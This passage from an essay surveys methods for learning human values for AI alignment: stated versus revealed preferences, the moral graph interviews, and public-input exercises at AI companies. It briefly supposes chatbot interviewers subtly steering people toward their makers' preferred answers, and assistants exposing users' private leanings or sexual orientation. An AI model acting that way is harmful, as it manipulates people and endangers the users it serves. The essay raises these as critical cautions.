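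Respondents gave quick answers of about 40 words each, so someone who didn't mention honesty may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently coded a sample agreed only moderately on what respondents were asking for, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No one compared what respondents would say in public with what they would say in private.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 of the conversations that participants had held with AI models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The researchers argue that training on such choices could make a model less truthful, even though people ask for truthfulness most often. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show why a choice is weak evidence against a stated value, since someone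 who doesn't notice an error can't be choosing it over the truth.

Engagement data raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a platform that tries to keep people online longer can trap them in compulsive scrolling that undermines their deeper goals. A record of their behavior shows only that they scrolled. Likewise, the data look the same whether someone puts career before family out of ambition or under pressure from others. Edelman and colleagues cite a good deal of research on the harms of such platforms but make no measurements of their own, so they don't estimate how far engagement departs from what users say they want.

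Critics also object to free text as evidence of what people value. People often write slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political side or stand for a complicated view about child welfare. After a long exchange with an AI model, it can be hard to tell which preferences a user started with and which he adopted because the model suggested them.

### Asking what people pay attention to

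In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman try to avoid both slogans and raw preferences. They start from Charles Taylor's idea that values are "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the wish for intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

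In one method, a chatbot interviews people about a difficult request to an AI model, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. If someone answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then summarizes their answer on a card. Someone whose first answer was obedience to a religious leader might end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience.

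Participants then compare two cards and judge which value is wiser for a given situation, meaning roughly that someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The researchers combine these judgments into a "moral graph", a network in which links run from less wise to wiser values. Unlike in a vote, a value that few people hold can rank highest if others recognize it as an improvement. On abortion, the values of women who had themselves sought advice about it often ranked highest.

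Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. They report that 89.1 percent felt well represented and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. These figures are high for such subjects, but they measure satisfaction with the process, not the accuracy of the cards.

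The researchers also claim that the method is harder to distort with rousing speeches or social pressure, because people know what to attend to only if they have often acted on the value. This is plausible for someone who means well but repeats a slogan he has hardly thought about, and the researchers limit their claim to well-meaning participants. It is less convincing for a thoughtful conformist, such as the manager's colleague who recites the promotion rule for personnel. He has sat through enough meetings to describe exactly what a fair manager looks for. Interviewing the same people once in confidence and once in front of colleagues would test the claim, but the trial did not do this.

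The method can also remove things people stand by. Someone who says that abortion is murder may mean exactly that, and may have held the view through years of argument. A card about seeking the advice of elders is gentler and easier to combine with other people's cards, but he might say it leaves out his main point. This is a kind of laundering, like Goodin's, except that the person helps to do it. Klingefjord and colleagues would reply that they are looking for the concern behind the belief, and many participants did say the interview clarified what mattered to them.

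Edelman and colleagues, a group that includes everyone who wrote the 2024 paper, present the moral graph as an example of what they call thick models of value, which specify what counts as a value but leave people to decide which values to hold. This fits well with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since developers should state openly any assumptions that a program needs and observation can't supply. Edelman and colleagues add that even a list of questions depends on such assumptions. To learn whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about cases in which telling the truth is unkind or keeping a promise requires a sacrifice, and she needs an idea of integrity to think of them. They concede that few systems yet use such models and that the work is mostly theoretical.

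### Public input at AI companies

In 2023, Anthropic had Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI model through Pol.is, an online platform that picks out statements with broad support. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the results included statements that an AI should be fun and that it should not give advice. It is hard to say whether these are values, policies or passing wishes, and two people who vote for the same statement may mean different things by it.

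More recent exercises collect reasons as well as votes. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had gathered views from more than 1,000 people around the world and compared them with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People's preferences often matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others, and set others aside on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing further in this kind of public feedback. The company made the final decision, so the participants were closer to Vermeule's advisory panel than to an electorate.

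In January 2026, OpenAI released a dataset of people's judgments on contested questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding out why people rank one answer above another. The method produces scoring guides that others can inspect, and scores based on these guides predicted rankings that the researchers had held back.

A sample record on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, shows how this works for the question of whether people should stop eating beef. The rater called two answers unacceptable because they imposed an opinion, then separately gave a personal ranking and a reason for it. This lets a person say that an answer isn't to her taste without saying that nobody should receive it. Paid comparisons usually force raters to combine those judgments into one choice, and Sagoff's students would have appreciated being able to separate them. The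 method separates taste from principle, but it doesn't separate public answers from private ones, because someone who thinks a view is disreputable may leave it out of both responses.

### Objections to each count

A developer who counts expressed values risks making a falsified norm permanent. Suppose the assistant refuses to write the jokes because 75 people said in the meeting that it should. Its users take the refusal as a sign that nearly everyone agrees. The 55 who privately disagree then have a little more reason to keep quiet, and the next meeting may produce 80 votes. Kuran described this process in whole societies. No study cited here has shown an AI system producing it, but a system that answers millions of people could plausibly speed it up. The same process would reinforce a worse norm. In a town that publicly despises a minority, an assistant trained on what people say in meetings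 would learn to express the same contempt.

Counting private answers ignores the judgment of the 20 people who disagreed with the rule on the form but supported it on reflection. Some of them may want the assistant to refuse because they know they would enjoy the jokes. A user may want software to hold him to a plan, as Ruth's friends held her to hers. An assistant that learns from his clicks will keep offering him what he asked for help resisting. A developer who applied Wentworth's test of felt attraction to clicks could make the same mistake.

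Reflection avoids these mistakes in the example, but someone has to guide it. If a chatbot interviews people, its questions may lead them toward the answers its makers prefer. Edelman and colleagues list distinguishing genuine help with moral thinking from subtle manipulation as an open problem. Guiding reflection is also more expensive than recording a click or a form, so a developer may interview a few hundred people and have a model guess what millions of others would conclude. Those guesses need the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann described, and users who never took part have no conclusions of their own to correct them with.

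An AI system that learns private values may also expose them. If the manager gives an AI agent his last 50 shortlists and asks it to draft the next one, an agent that predicts his choices well will put his old schoolmates at the top. When his deputy sees the draft, it will reveal a pull towards them that he has kept to himself. The harm could be far greater in a country that punishes same-sex relationships, if an assistant inferred a man's orientation from what he reads and adjusted its suggestions on a screen he shares with his family.
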